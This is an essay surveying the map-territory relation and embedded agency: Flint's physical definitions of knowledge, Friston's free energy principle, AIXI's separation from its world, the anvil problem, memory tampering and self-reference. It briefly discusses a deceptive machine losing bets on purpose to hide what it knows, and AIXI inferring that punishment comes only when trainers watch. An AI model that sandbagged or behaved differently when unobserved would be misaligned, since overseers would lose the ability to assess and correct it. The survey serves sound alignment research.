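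Agreement between maps isn't enough to make them correct, though. For much of the seventeenth century, European mapmakers copied from one another the mistake of showing California as an island, and translating between their maps would have preserved it. Gorard can reply that he means every possible model that fits the data, including those that nobody has drawn. But then a map belongs to the class only if it fits the data, so the account relies on a match with something other than maps. The account also has trouble with the photon beyond the horizon. Some models that fit all possible observations include the photon and others do not, so the models don't agree on whether it exists. If there is still a fact about whether it does, the territory contains more than the maps have in common.

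Gorard thinks his view is testable because it implies that the relations between the words for "apple" in every language should be enough to reconstruct the concept of an apple. A successful reconstruction would be impressive, but it would only show how much people have recorded about apples in their languages.

### Finding a map in a lump of matter

All these accounts assume that we already have the map. In *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), Alex Flint, an independent AI alignment researcher, asks how anyone could find one. He wants to define, in terms of physics, what it would mean for knowledge to accumulate in one part of a closed physical system. If his robot vacuum had learned a great deal about human psychology, for example, he would want to know. He couldn't rely on questioning it, or even on offering it bets, because a deceptive machine might lose money on purpose to seem ignorant.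 He therefore wants a definition that he could apply to the machine's insides.

A computer can store a map of a coast as a string of zeros and ones, which looks nothing like a coast. This counts against the proposal that a region of a system holds knowledge if it comes to resemble the rest of the system.

Mutual information avoids that difficulty, since a string can carry information about a coast without looking like the coast. But nearly everything else can carry such information too. Light that has bounced off people and buildings strikes a rock and disturbs particular electrons on its surface, so the rock carries information about human affairs. Yudkowsky's claim that a rock is no evidence about anyone's shoelaces therefore holds for what a walker can see of the rock, but probably not for the exact state of every electron.

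*Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (Flint, 2021) and the posts that follow it next consider counting only the information in a digital layer, such as a computer's zeros and ones, as knowledge. People can predict how the states of such a layer change without knowing the physics beneath. An ordinary rock has no such layer. But under this definition, a video camera that records continuously would know far more than a person watching the same scene, even though only the person builds a model of the scene and acts on that model.

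The most developed proposal, from *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (Flint, 2021), ties knowledge to action. In Flint's example, a computer searches the sky for a satellite and has only enough power to send it one message. At first, the computer has a fair chance of success wherever the satellite is. As signals come in, it settles on one position, and it would then do badly if the satellite were anywhere else. Flint infers that gaining knowledge means committing to the world being a certain way.

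He makes this into a test with go-karts. A kart with a camera plans its way round a right-hand bend, and at the last moment the experimenter swaps in a left-hand one. The kart steers worse than it would have if it had been approaching a left-hand bend all along, and how much worse measures what it had learned about the road. A simpler kart drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects itself, so the swap makes no difference to it. The swap would still make no difference if the simple kart recorded all its sensor data on a hard drive that it never consulted, so the test also excludes a video camera that only records.

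A definition that says knowledge accumulates only if someone acts on it fails for a ship whose crew draw an accurate chart of a coast and then sink with it. Nobody ever acts on the chart, so by this definition no knowledge accumulated aboard, but anyone who had boarded the ship could have seen it accumulating.

An obvious fix is to ask how well a sailor would do if he had taken the chart off the ship in time. Charlie Steiner suggested in a comment that people credit the ship with knowledge because they expect someone to read its map. The answer then depends on the reader, and a clever enough reader might work out chemistry from an ordinary stone. Flint believes there must still be an objective difference between the stone and an alien artefact inscribed so that any intelligent species could decode it. Another commenter suggested that the difference might lie in how easily an agent could get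 usable answers out of an object. A computer that stored only scrambled codes of everything it observed would hold plenty of information that nobody could use.

This approach seems the most promising, though it makes knowledge a matter of degree and relative to the reader's abilities. A student can learn chemistry from a textbook in a term, but nobody now alive could learn it from a stone. Nobody in the discussion turned the idea into a definition precise enough to apply to a robot vacuum.

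A map needs a reader before it can be correct or incorrect. A row of pebbles is neither right nor wrong until somebody or something uses it to stand for sheep. Ngo makes the same point about a nerve cell that represents his grandmother. The cell represents her only because of its connections to the rest of his brain, which bring up her name and memories of her, and to the arms with which he hugs her. How a map is used determines what it is about, and whether it is correct then depends on the world.

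### The map-territory fallacy fallacy

Under the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, almost everything counts as a map in some sense. The principle divides a system into a thing's internal states, the external states of its surroundings, and boundary states through which the two affect each other. A scientist can then read the internal states as an estimate of the external ones. For instance, a stone warms and cools with the air around it, so a physicist could treat the stone's internal temperature as an estimate of the air temperature.

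If b stands for the boundary states and μ for the internal ones, then

free energy = −log p(b, μ) + D.

The first term, called surprisal, is large when the thing is in an unusual state for it, such as a fish being on dry land. D measures how far the estimate is from the correct probabilities for the surroundings, given b and μ. If the correct probability of warm air is 80% and the internal state encodes 50%, D is about 0.32 bits. It is zero when the internal state encodes 80%. Since D is never negative, a thing that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprisal low. According to the principle, scientists can describe anything that lasts as if it were keeping its free energy low, and so as if it were drawing inferences about its surroundings.

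Critics reply that inference belongs to the scientist's equations. The philosopher Thomas van Es has argued that a scientist can model an organism in this way without the organism having any model of its own. In the critics' view, to think otherwise is to mistake the map for the territory. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022, revised 2025) calls this accusation itself a fallacy.

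Ramstead and colleagues defend the theory mainly by separating the two models it contains. The scientist models the whole system, and within that model, the thing's internal states model its surroundings. They therefore describe the theory as a map of whatever in the world acts like a map. This is a fair answer to anyone who claims that a model of a modeller must be confused, since a biographer can describe a cartographer's beliefs without mixing them up with her own.

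But the critics dispute whether the thing holds a model at all, and the defence assumes that it does. Ramstead and colleagues argue that anything that estimates a statistic holds probabilistic beliefs, by mathematical definition. They also grant that, on one reading of the theory, things that affect each other model each other only in a "very trivial sense". In that sense the stone has beliefs about the weather. Flint's rock raised the same problem, and a definition that includes both the rock and the cartographer can't be used to identify which systems have maps that they use.

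Ramstead and colleagues also argue that the free energy principle gives the best possible model of such a system, which limits what any map could be and blurs the line between map and territory. But a thing need not contain a copy of its best available description. An astronomer predicts where a planet will be by solving equations that the planet itself does not solve. Ramstead and colleagues accept that some scientists mistake their models for reality. For scientists to show that they are not making the same mistake about a brain, they would need evidence about the brain itself, such as how its owner copes when the surroundings change without warning, as they did for the go-kart at the bend.

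## Agents modelled as standing outside their world

Flint and Friston start from a single physical system and look for a map inside it. AI theorists more often start with an agent and a separate environment, and fix in advance how each can affect the other. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University and Google DeepMind, built the best-known theory of an ideal agent this way. Separating the two keeps the mathematics manageable, but the agent's map then omits its own reasoning.

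### Two machines that exchange symbols

In Hutter's model, the agent sends an action to the environment, the environment sends back a percept, and the cycle repeats. Each percept consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number whose total over time the agent tries to maximize.

*Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) illustrates the model with two Turing machines, Alice and Everett. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes according to a fixed list of rules. Alice is the agent, and Everett stands for everything else that matters to Alice's success. Each machine has a private work tape for its calculations, and whatever it writes on its output tape appears on the other machine's input tape.

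Suppose both machines write only 0s and 1s, and Alice considers four hypotheses about Everett, each with a probability of 0.25. Everett may always write 0, always write 1, copy Alice's last symbol, or write its opposite. Alice writes 1 and receives 1. "Always 0" and "opposite" predicted a 0, so their probabilities fall to zero, and the probabilities of "always 1" and "copy" rise to 0.5 each.

Alice's goal is to receive 1s. If Alice writes 1 again, both remaining hypotheses predict a 1 in return. If Alice writes 0, only "always 1" predicts a 1, so the probability of getting a 1 is 0.5. Alice therefore keeps writing 1 forever and never finds out which hypothesis is true, but it still receives a 1 every time. Had Everett's first reply been 0, "always 0" and "opposite" would have remained, and Alice would have switched to writing 0, because only a 0 could get a 1 in return.

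All four of Alice's hypotheses concern what Everett writes in response to what Alice writes. In none of them does Everett erase Alice's work tape or smash the machine. Bensinger illustrates what this leaves out with a robot that falls into a volcano. The volcano destroys the robot, which is different from feeding unhelpful symbols into its sensors.

Bensinger calls an agent Cartesian if it treats itself as separate from the physical universe, able to perceive physical processes and perhaps alter them, but not identical with any of them. The name comes from the philosopher René Descartes, who held that a mind and a brain affect each other but that each could exist without the other. Other writers call such agents dualistic. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such an agent Alexei and contrasts it with Emmy, an agent that is part of its world. A Cartesian agent can still accept that its thoughts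 exist, and so that its map belongs to the territory in a broad sense. Bensinger told a reader that the agent's mistake is to rule out any physical description of those thoughts.

### Solomonoff's prior

Four hypotheses are enough for Everett, but reasoning about the whole world takes many more. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis at once. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) presents it as combining two old maxims. Epicurus advised people to keep every theory that fits what they have seen, and William of Ockham advised them to prefer the simplest. Solomonoff's method keeps all the theories that fit and gives the simpler ones more weight.

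Let x be the string of symbols received so far, and let U be a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program. The prior weight of x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)).

The sum covers every program p that makes U print a string beginning with x, except those that add unused bits to a shorter program. The length of p in bits is ℓ(p), so each extra bit halves a program's weight. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

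Suppose that only three programs fit the data, with lengths of 5, 7 and 8 bits. Their weights are 1/32, 1/128 and 1/256, in the ratio 8:2:1. If the shortest program prints a 1 next and the others print a 0, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is 8/11, or about 0.73. If the next bit turns out to be a 0, the shortest program is ruled out, and the other two have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

A well-known theorem limits this method's errors. If a computable process generates the data, and the shortest program for that process is K bits long, the expected total of the squared errors in the predictions is at most K × ln 2, even over an endless sequence. The predictions therefore become almost as good as those of someone who knew the process from the start. However, no computer can calculate M exactly, because no general procedure can tell which programs will ever print x.

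### AIXI's choice of actions

AIXI is Hutter's combination of this method of prediction with a rule for choosing actions. Write aₖ for the action in cycle k, eₖ for the percept that follows, rₖ for the reward in that percept, and m for the last cycle that the agent takes into account. AIXI chooses

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × W,

where

W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ.

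Each program q is a possible environment. It takes AIXI's actions as input and prints percepts, each one before it reads the actions that come later. W is the total weight of the programs that would print a given series of percepts in response to a given series of actions. A program that has already printed a wrong percept contributes nothing, which is how AIXI learns. The square bracket holds the total future reward, each Σ(e) adds up the possibilities for one percept, and each "max" selects the best action for one later cycle. The "arg max" at the front picks out the action to take now. (Dividing by the weight of the history so far would turn W into a probability, but it would not change which action comes out best.)

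The term U(q, a₁…aₘ) separates AIXI from its world. The program q takes the actions as inputs, so it does not have to account for where they come from, and AIXI never treats its own past actions as evidence about what sort of world it is in. A program can affect AIXI only through the percepts it prints, and it is fixed in advance that AIXI receives a 1 when the program prints a 1.

The "max" signs also separate AIXI from its world. AIXI always plans as if, in cycle m, it will still be choosing the best action by the same rule and with a complete record of what has happened. No q can change that, because the maximising happens outside every q.

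### The anvil problem

Bensinger made three criticisms of AIXI's design, some of them drawn from Yudkowsky's earlier arguments. He argued that AIXI cannot foresee its own end, that it has no reason to improve its own reasoning, and that its goals concern only its own percepts. The last is a separate problem about what such an agent would want.

The usual illustration of the first complaint is a robot that runs AIXI on an impossibly powerful chip and drops an anvil on its head to see what happens. In *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between a critic called Rob and an invented defender called Xia, Bensinger suggests that a robot that has spent its life in a laboratory will probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory after the anvil falls. If grit has sometimes blocked its camera, it may expect a clearer view once the lens is gone.

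Xia proposes adding programs that halt. Rob replies that a halting instruction takes extra bits, and that nothing in the agent's experience so far can have favoured it. For every program that fits the past and then halts when the anvil lands, a shorter one fits the past equally well and keeps printing. If the instruction adds ten bits, the halting program has 1/1024 of the shorter program's weight.

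Xia then points out that a Solomonoff reasoner can expect some sequences to go blank. After seeing 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, for example, it might well expect a 2 followed by endless 0s. Rob agrees, but replies that the percepts leading up to a cliff edge don't follow such a regular countdown, and that every run of 0s the agent has seen before has ended.

An AIXI specialist who answered Bensinger anonymously saw no real difference between an end to all percepts and a constant percept, such as blackness, with the worst possible reward forever. A program can easily print that, so AIXI already considers it. The specialist agreed that AIXI might not know anvils are dangerous before one hits it, but said the same is true of anything that learns, including people. A reader of the dialogue made a similar point, that children would often maim themselves through such mistakes if their parents weren't watching.

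Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, showed that AIXI's hypotheses include endings even without Xia's amendment. Some programs print x and then run for ever without printing anything more. They count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such a defective set of probabilities a semimeasure. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies:

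L = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a).

Here ν is an environment, h the history so far, a the action just taken, and the sum covers every possible next percept e. If those percepts have a total probability of 0.97, the probability of death is 0.03. So AIXI can represent an end to its percepts. Rob's argument about extra bits is still relevant, because a program that stops producing percepts just when the anvil lands must encode when to stop.

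Martin and colleagues also proved the specialist right about constant percepts, with one qualification. Under a version of the choice rule that still counts rewards earned before death, an agent that maximises reward behaves exactly as if death were a state in which every percept brings a reward of 0. Suppose an action gives a 0.9 chance of surviving with a reward of 0.8. Its expected reward is 0.72, whether the remaining 0.1 is the chance of receiving no percept or the chance of receiving a reward of 0.

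Death gives the agent a reward of 0, but 0 need not be the worst reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the same agent seeks death, because a life that earned 0.6 per cycle now earns −0.4, which is worse than 0. In ordinary problems, subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the agent's behaviour. Here it does, because nobody wrote the reward for death into the program, so it stays at 0 when the others change. Death therefore gives the worst possible reward only if the designer keeps all other rewards at 0 or above.

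*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) argues that the shortfall in probability can represent ignorance about what comes next just as naturally as it can represent death. Suppose that a reward of 1 has probability 0.6, a reward of 0 has probability 0.3, and the last tenth is missing. If the missing tenth is death, the expected reward is 0.6. If it is ignorance, the expected reward is between 0.6 and 0.7, and a cautious agent will use the lower figure. Wyeth and Hutter recover AIXI's standard way of valuing actions as a special case of this approach, but for more general goals the death reading allows values that theirs cannot reproduce. An agent can therefore avoid death, as its designer wishes, without any hypothesis specifically about dying.

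### What an agent can learn from surviving

The longer AIXI survives in a dangerous environment, the more it also tends to underestimate the danger. Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment with a safe one that gives the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills the agent. Suppose the agent is in the risky environment, which kills it with probability 0.1 in each cycle, and begins by giving each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. Its estimate of the chance of dying in the next cycle is then 0.05. Each cycle that it survives multiplies the odds on the risky hypothesis by 0.9, so its estimate falls to about 0.026 after ten cycles and about 0.0005 after fifty, while the true chance remains 0.1. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky hypothesis, and the agent cannot learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the danger on the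 path it follows converges to zero, however risky the path is.

The result does not apply to risks that AIXI never takes. Martin and colleagues describe an agent that can either stay put, which is always safe, or jump off a cliff, which is always fatal. While it stays put, the hypothesis that jumping is fatal and the otherwise identical hypothesis that jumping is safe predict the same percepts, so their relative odds never change. An agent that initially believed jumping was very dangerous will keep believing it.

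Whether the robot drops the anvil therefore depends on its starting weights and on how much reward it expects to gain. With Rob's ten extra bits, and assuming for simplicity that the halting program and its rival are the only two hypotheses, the robot gives death a probability of about 0.001. If its remaining life is worth 500 units of reward, the expected loss from the experiment is about half a unit, and the robot won't drop the anvil unless it expects to gain more than that. So a low probability of death is not enough to show that AIXI would destroy itself.

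The ten bits also depend on the machine U. On an odd enough machine, programs might stop printing unless they contained extra bits to make them continue, which would make halting the simpler hypothesis. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) makes the wider point that the choice of U undermines existing claims that AIXI is optimal, and concludes that AIXI is a "relative theory".

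Both Xia and the specialist suggest teaching AIXI about danger before it encounters any, much as adults teach children. The trainers could lower its reward whenever it lifts an anvil or walks towards a volcano. Xia adds that a Solomonoff reasoner that has encountered eight deadly things, each more painful the closer it got, should predict the ninth very well. Rob objects that this wouldn't help a robot that has to rescue climbers from cliffs, because it must go near the edge, where one wrong step is fatal. He also points out that AIXI would notice the trainer's hand moving to the punishment button each time, and would correctly infer that no punishment follows when nobody is there. This is a good objection because it doesn't rely on AIXI predicting badly, and a better predictor would learn sooner that the punishments depend on the trainers.

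People also see others like themselves die and infer that they could die too. Bensinger argues that AIXI cannot make this inference. It could learn that anvils stop other robots from moving, but nothing in its rule identifies those robots as similar to AIXI.

In the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, a reader proposed getting around this by putting several AIXItl machines in a room with cameras and mirrors. AIXItl is Hutter's computable version of AIXI, which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle. Someone objected that when one machine is destroyed, the others merely receive a new percept, and that a full model of an AIXItl is too big to be one of its own hypotheses. The reader then added cables that let each machine read the others' percepts. After some years, the simplest program that explains a machine's own percepts and its neighbours' might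 be one that produces them all in the same way. If an anvil then fell on one machine and its percepts turned to garbage, the rest would have a reason to avoid anvils. This seems possible, since "an anvil, then garbage" is a short pattern that requires no full model of any machine, but nobody has shown that it would happen.

Fatal mistakes are a problem for any learner, so the anvil example is not the best test of the separation between agent and world. A commenter on *Bridge Collapse* noted that researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, already know about this problem and usually avoid it by assuming that an agent can recover from any action. Bensinger leaves immortality out of his definition of a Cartesian agent. Part of the complaint still holds, because AIXI has no direct way to learn about its own destruction from the destruction of others.

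### Damage to the reasoning itself

Bensinger's complaint about altered reasoning follows more directly from AIXI's choice rule. Under this rule, AIXI assumes that every future action will be the best one given everything it has perceived, but a blow to the chip or a fault in its memory could make this assumption false. Xia suggests a scanner that reads the robot's transistors and feeds the results to AIXI as percepts. Rob replies that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's readings but would still assume its later choices will be perfect.

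The specialist answered that tampering is just another kind of environment. Suppose that from cycle 718 onwards somebody rewires the robot so that action a₁ does what a₂ used to do. AIXI records that it chose a₁, sees the wrong arm extend, and gives more weight to programs that include the switch. It handles altered sensors the same way. The change must be computable for AIXI to learn it, but no computable agent could fully learn an uncomputable change either.

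This reply works for crossed wires, dead motors and even a chip that freezes, because a program q can ignore AIXI's actions from some cycle onwards. It is less convincing when the damage is to memory. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, point out that theorists usually give an agent like AIXI a perfect record of its history, whereas a real agent's memory is part of the environment and can be modified by it.

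Suppose a robot has learned the three-digit code of a safe, and opening the safe earns a reward of 1. Someone offers it a reward of 0.5 to press a button that erases the code from its memory, after which it will have one try at the safe. A robot following AIXI's rule plans its later action as if it will still have its complete history, including the code, so it expects to open the safe even after the erasure. It values pressing the button at 1.5 and refusing at 1, so it presses. But it then has to guess among a thousand codes, so the expected reward from pressing is only 0.501.

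The specialist could reply that some program q correctly predicts that the safe will almost never open after the button is pressed, whatever code AIXI enters. But q is longer than the program that predicts the safe will keep working, so AIXI needs experience of such buttons before it will favour q. If the button also erases the memory of having pressed it, the robot never gains that experience. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob raises the case of tampering that the agent then forgets, and Xia answers that trainers can punish the agent for getting close to it, though this works only for buttons the trainers know about.

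Orseau and Ring also prove that in some environments with such memories, only an agent that acts at random can be optimal. For example, suppose a door opens when someone presses the left button and then the right, but the agent loses its memory after every press. An agent that always makes the same choice in the same state will press one button forever, while an agent that chooses by tossing a coin has a one in four chance of pressing left then right in any two presses, and will eventually open the door.

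This charge therefore still holds, at least for memory. The specialist's defence assumed a "fantastic chip" that the world affects only through its inputs and outputs. The defence is sound for such a chip, but no robot will have one.

The specialist used the same assumption to answer the complaint that AIXI won't improve itself, arguing that a chip that already computes AIXI needs no upgrade and that AIXI could learn that better motors or cameras bring more reward. An ordinary chip that only approximates AIXI would gain a great deal from more memory or speed. But an agent that plans as if its later choices will be perfect has no reason to use resources to improve them.

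### AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

Every hypothesis that AIXI considers is a program, and no program computes AIXI, so AIXI isn't among its own hypotheses. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI isn't even limit computable, so no program can find its choices by revising a guess until it settles on the right answer. They also describe a limit-computable agent whose expected reward comes within any chosen margin of the best possible. AIXItl is computable, but its own program is longer than l bits, so it isn't among its own hypotheses either. It needs roughly t × 2^l steps per cycle, which is more than 10^300 when l is 1,000.

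Bensinger takes this to mean that no amount of evidence could convince AIXI that it exists. The specialist replied that people don't grasp every detail of their own minds either, and suspected, without proof, that no agent can. Xia says a brain can think about a galaxy without being as complex as one. These replies are enough for most practical purposes, since a robot can learn that a flat battery stops it without simulating its own chip.

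The omission matters more for the theorem about prediction errors, which applies only if a computable process generates the percepts. That can be true even though AIXI is uncomputable, provided AIXI affects the world only through its actions, because the program q receives those actions as input and doesn't have to compute them. But a physical chip also gives off heat that varies with its calculations, and somebody could open the case and read its circuits. If such effects changed the percepts, there might be no q that reproduces them exactly, and then the theorem would not apply.

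An agent can lose a guarantee without failing, though. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove the failures that critics usually only assert. Wyeth had looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI cannot work as part of its world and had not found one. He and Hutter concentrate on a variant of AIXI that treats its actions and percepts as a single string and predicts both, so its hypotheses must also explain its own behaviour.

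The results are mixed, and they follow from earlier work on strings in which only some of the symbols obey a computable rule. A version of Solomonoff's method that rescales its probabilities to add up to 1 can learn the rule for those symbols even when the rest have no pattern. The original version, whose probabilities add up to less than 1, can miss even very simple rules of this kind.

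## Maps that lie inside the territory they describe

If an agent is part of the world, its map is too, so a complete map would have to include itself. The American philosopher Josiah Royce described this difficulty in 1899, in a passage that *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity* reprints. He imagined levelling a piece of ground in England and drawing on it a map of the country, exact down to the smallest marking on the surface. The map is one of those markings, so it must contain a picture of itself, which must contain another, and so on without end. Royce knew that nobody could draw such a map. He wanted to show how a single plan can imply an infinite collection, and he observed that if any map in the series had no map inside it, the mapmaker would have failed.

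The arithmetic is easier with a road than with England. Suppose a straight road is 1,000 km long, and a 1:100 map of it, 10 km long, lies along the road from km 300 to km 310. The point x km along the road then appears on the map at km

300 + x/100.

The map's ends, at km 300 and km 310, appear on it at km 303 and km 303.1, so the map contains a picture of itself 100 m long. That picture contains a second, 1 m long, which contains a third, 1 cm long. The seventh would be about as long as an atom is wide, too small to draw in ink.

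Exactly one mark on the map lies at the place it stands for. To find it, set x = 300 + x/100, which gives 0.99x = 300 and x ≈ 303.03 km. A "you are here" arrow belongs at this point, and the nested maps all converge on it. Mathematicians call this a fixed point of the rule because the rule leaves it unchanged. Royce noted that his maps of England would also cluster around a point whose position one could determine exactly.

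Korzybski borrowed the example in 1931. He called the endless series "self-reflexiveness" and said that language has it too, since people use language to talk about language. *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity* objects that no real map is like this, and that Korzybski forced the parallel because his theory of language needed it. That seems right about paper maps. But the comparison with language suggests a point Korzybski didn't develop, which is that something can describe itself without containing a smaller copy of itself, as the sentence "this sentence has five words" does.

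Whether something can represent a world it belongs to depends on what the representation has to do, so Royce's map does not show that this is always impossible. Telling apart all the states the world could be in, describing oneself, and predicting what someone will do are different tasks, and each has its own limit.

### Telling every state apart

A memory inside a world cannot distinguish more states of that world than it has states of its own. In a world of five switches, for example, three might serve as an observer's memory. The world has 32 possible states and the memory has 8, so each memory state is compatible with four states of the world, which differ only in the two switches outside the memory. If the observer copied those two switches into its memory, it would know the state of the whole world. But only 8 of the 32 states could then occur, because the copying rules out the others.

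Counting rules out a complete map inside its own territory only if the territory is finite. A 10 km line has as many points as a 1,000 km line, which is why Royce could ask for a point-by-point map. *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995) argues for a more general limit, that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that includes the observer. This limit applies whether the system is classical or quantum, and whether it is deterministic or partly random.

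A small map can still be accurate about the world's actual state. "A million switches, all off" is a short and complete description of a large system. But such descriptions are rare. Of all strings of a million bits, fewer than one in a thousand have a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself, because there are far fewer short descriptions than strings. A small map can be complete only if its territory is very regular.

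### Describing oneself

The regress in Royce's map comes from describing by drawing. Instructions can avoid it, as this one does:

Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

An instruction can be worded so that anyone who obeys it writes out the whole instruction. Programmers call a program that prints its own code a quine. *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) explains how to build one from two parts that print each other. The first part prints a stored text, which is the code of the second part. The second part takes that text, works out what program would print it, and writes that program in front of the text. The first part holds a copy of the second, but the second can reconstruct the first by a rule instead of storing a copy, which avoids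 an infinite regress.

The formula 300 + x/100 describes the endless series of nested maps of the road, which no one could draw in full. Applying it repeatedly gives the position of any mark on any of the maps. One short formula is enough because each map repeats the one above it.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that any program can be written to use its own code. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a version of this result, Kleene's recursion theorem, in which every program has a number and f is any computable rule that turns each program's number into the number of some program. For every such f, there is a program e that behaves exactly like program f(e). For instance, if f turns x into the number of a program that prints x, then e prints its own number, from which anyone can recover its code.

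*A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* gives this short proof in symbols. For any program m, there is a program s(m) that runs m on m's own number, applies f to the output, and then behaves like the program whose number f returns. Rewriting m as s(m) is routine, so some program t can do it. Taking m to be t, the program s(t) runs t on t's own number, which yields s(t). It then applies f and behaves like program f(s(t)), so s(t) is the program e required by the theorem.

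A programmer can therefore write any program as if it had its own code to consult. AIXI, being uncomputable, has no code to consult.

Self-copying machines raised the same worry as self-description. Some people argued in the last century that no physical system could copy itself without destroying itself, until John von Neumann designed a machine that could, in a world made of cells on a grid. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, remarks that von Neumann's proof is essentially Kleene's, and uses the recursion theorem to prove that a computer can work out the complete state of its own universe at any chosen later moment, including its own state. The proof requires that the universe follow computable rules and that the computer be able to run any program and add memory without limit. Because its memory can grow, the counting argument about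 switches doesn't apply. Wolpert does not claim that our universe meets these conditions.

This looks like Royce's map, because the simulated universe contains a computer that is simulating the universe. A delay avoids the problem, because the simulation of each moment finishes only after that moment has passed. Suppose the computer takes ten steps to simulate one step of the universe. By step 1,000, it has simulated the first 100 steps. The simulated computer has simulated 10, and the computer inside that simulation has simulated 1. The series ends there because time in this universe comes in whole steps. The real computer finishes simulating step 1,000 at step 10,000, so it produces a perfect history rather than a forecast.

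Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, also uses the recursion theorem to show that a system that can run any program can contain a complete description of itself. He adds that this is "no entitlement to omniscience". No general procedure can determine which programs will eventually stop, so an agent may have its complete code and still not know what it will do.

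### Predicting someone who reads the prediction

A forecaster announces which way a walker will turn at a fork, and the walker always does the opposite. No announced forecast can be correct, however much the forecaster knows about her, because her rule has no fixed point, unlike the road map's rule, which had one. The forecaster could be right every time by sealing the forecast in an envelope until she has turned. *Embedded Agency*, a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that if someone has the walker's policy, either the forecaster is not accurate or it doesn't share its forecasts with her.

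A program doesn't need to be given the forecast, because it can compute the forecast itself. Suppose someone claims to have a program P that reads the code of any program whose output is 0 or 1 and always predicts the output correctly. By Kleene's recursion theorem, another program can obtain its own code, run P on it, and output the digit P did not predict, so P is wrong about that program. A program's ability to describe itself therefore limits what other programs can predict. P might still be right about every program that lacks the time to run P.

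Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the problem of a map that lies inside its territory with a story about a road under construction. Someone has to map the road's final route, but the builders will see the map and build whatever proves it wrong. Game theorists face the same problem in rock-paper-scissors, where two players who could predict each other would each try to act against the prediction. They solve it by letting the players choose at random. If both players choose each move with probability 1/3, each can hold a correct belief about the other, and neither gains by changing strategy.

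Probabilities can help with the walker too, but only if she responds to them gradually. If she hears that she will turn left with probability p and then does so with probability 1 − p, a forecast of one half is correct. If instead she turns right whenever p is at least one half and left otherwise, no number will do. (Reflective oracles, an idealised device for reasoning about other reasoners, get round this by answering at random where any definite answer would refute itself.)

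### Learning when no hypothesis is true

*Embedded Agency* discusses what these limits mean for a learning agent. The standard Bayesian account assumes realizability: the true world is among the agent's hypotheses and has nonzero prior probability. An agent larger than its environment could meet this assumption by storing every way the environment might be. An agent inside the environment can't store even one exact model, since the model would have to include the agent in every detail. Demski and Garrabrant write, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." Taken alone, that is a little too strong, since a quine holds a full description of its own code. But an agent also needs room for its changing memories, the rest of the world, and all the rival hypotheses.

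Even without realizability, an agent's loss is bounded relative to that of each of its hypotheses. A predictor's loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. If an agent gives hypothesis h a prior probability of π(h), its total loss will never exceed that of h by more than log₂(1/π(h)) bits, because the agent's probability for any series of data is an average over its hypotheses, weighted by their priors, and so is at least π(h) times the probability that h gave. With a prior of 1/8, for example, the agent never falls more than 3 bits behind h, even if h is false. AIXI therefore predicts nearly as well as any given computable predictor in any world, which is why Demski and Garrabrant think it misleading to say that AIXI assumes a computable world.

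However, an agent can predict nearly as well as its best hypothesis without ever finding the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.75 or that it is 0.25. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.75 by three, and each tail divides them by three. When heads are five ahead, the odds are 243 to 1, and the agent expects heads next time with a probability of almost 75%. When tails are five ahead, it expects tails just as strongly. Over a long run of fair tosses, the lead keeps switching between heads and tails, so the agent will forever alternate between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other.

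The survey lists such endless swings among the things that can go wrong, along with probabilities that don't match frequencies, bad estimates of averages and hidden quantities, and mistakes about causes. A designer who sees the coin can fix that agent by adding the hypothesis that the coin is fair. If Demski and Garrabrant are right, this fix isn't available for an agent that must model a whole world containing itself, because the missing hypothesis is too big to add.

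The problem is worse when the territory includes other agents. Two players might each try to predict the other by running the other's program. Each program then starts a copy of the other, which starts a copy of the first, and neither ever reaches an answer. Realizability, the assumption that each player has the true description of the other among its hypotheses, is unrealistic here and, depending on how the players reason, can also be contradictory.

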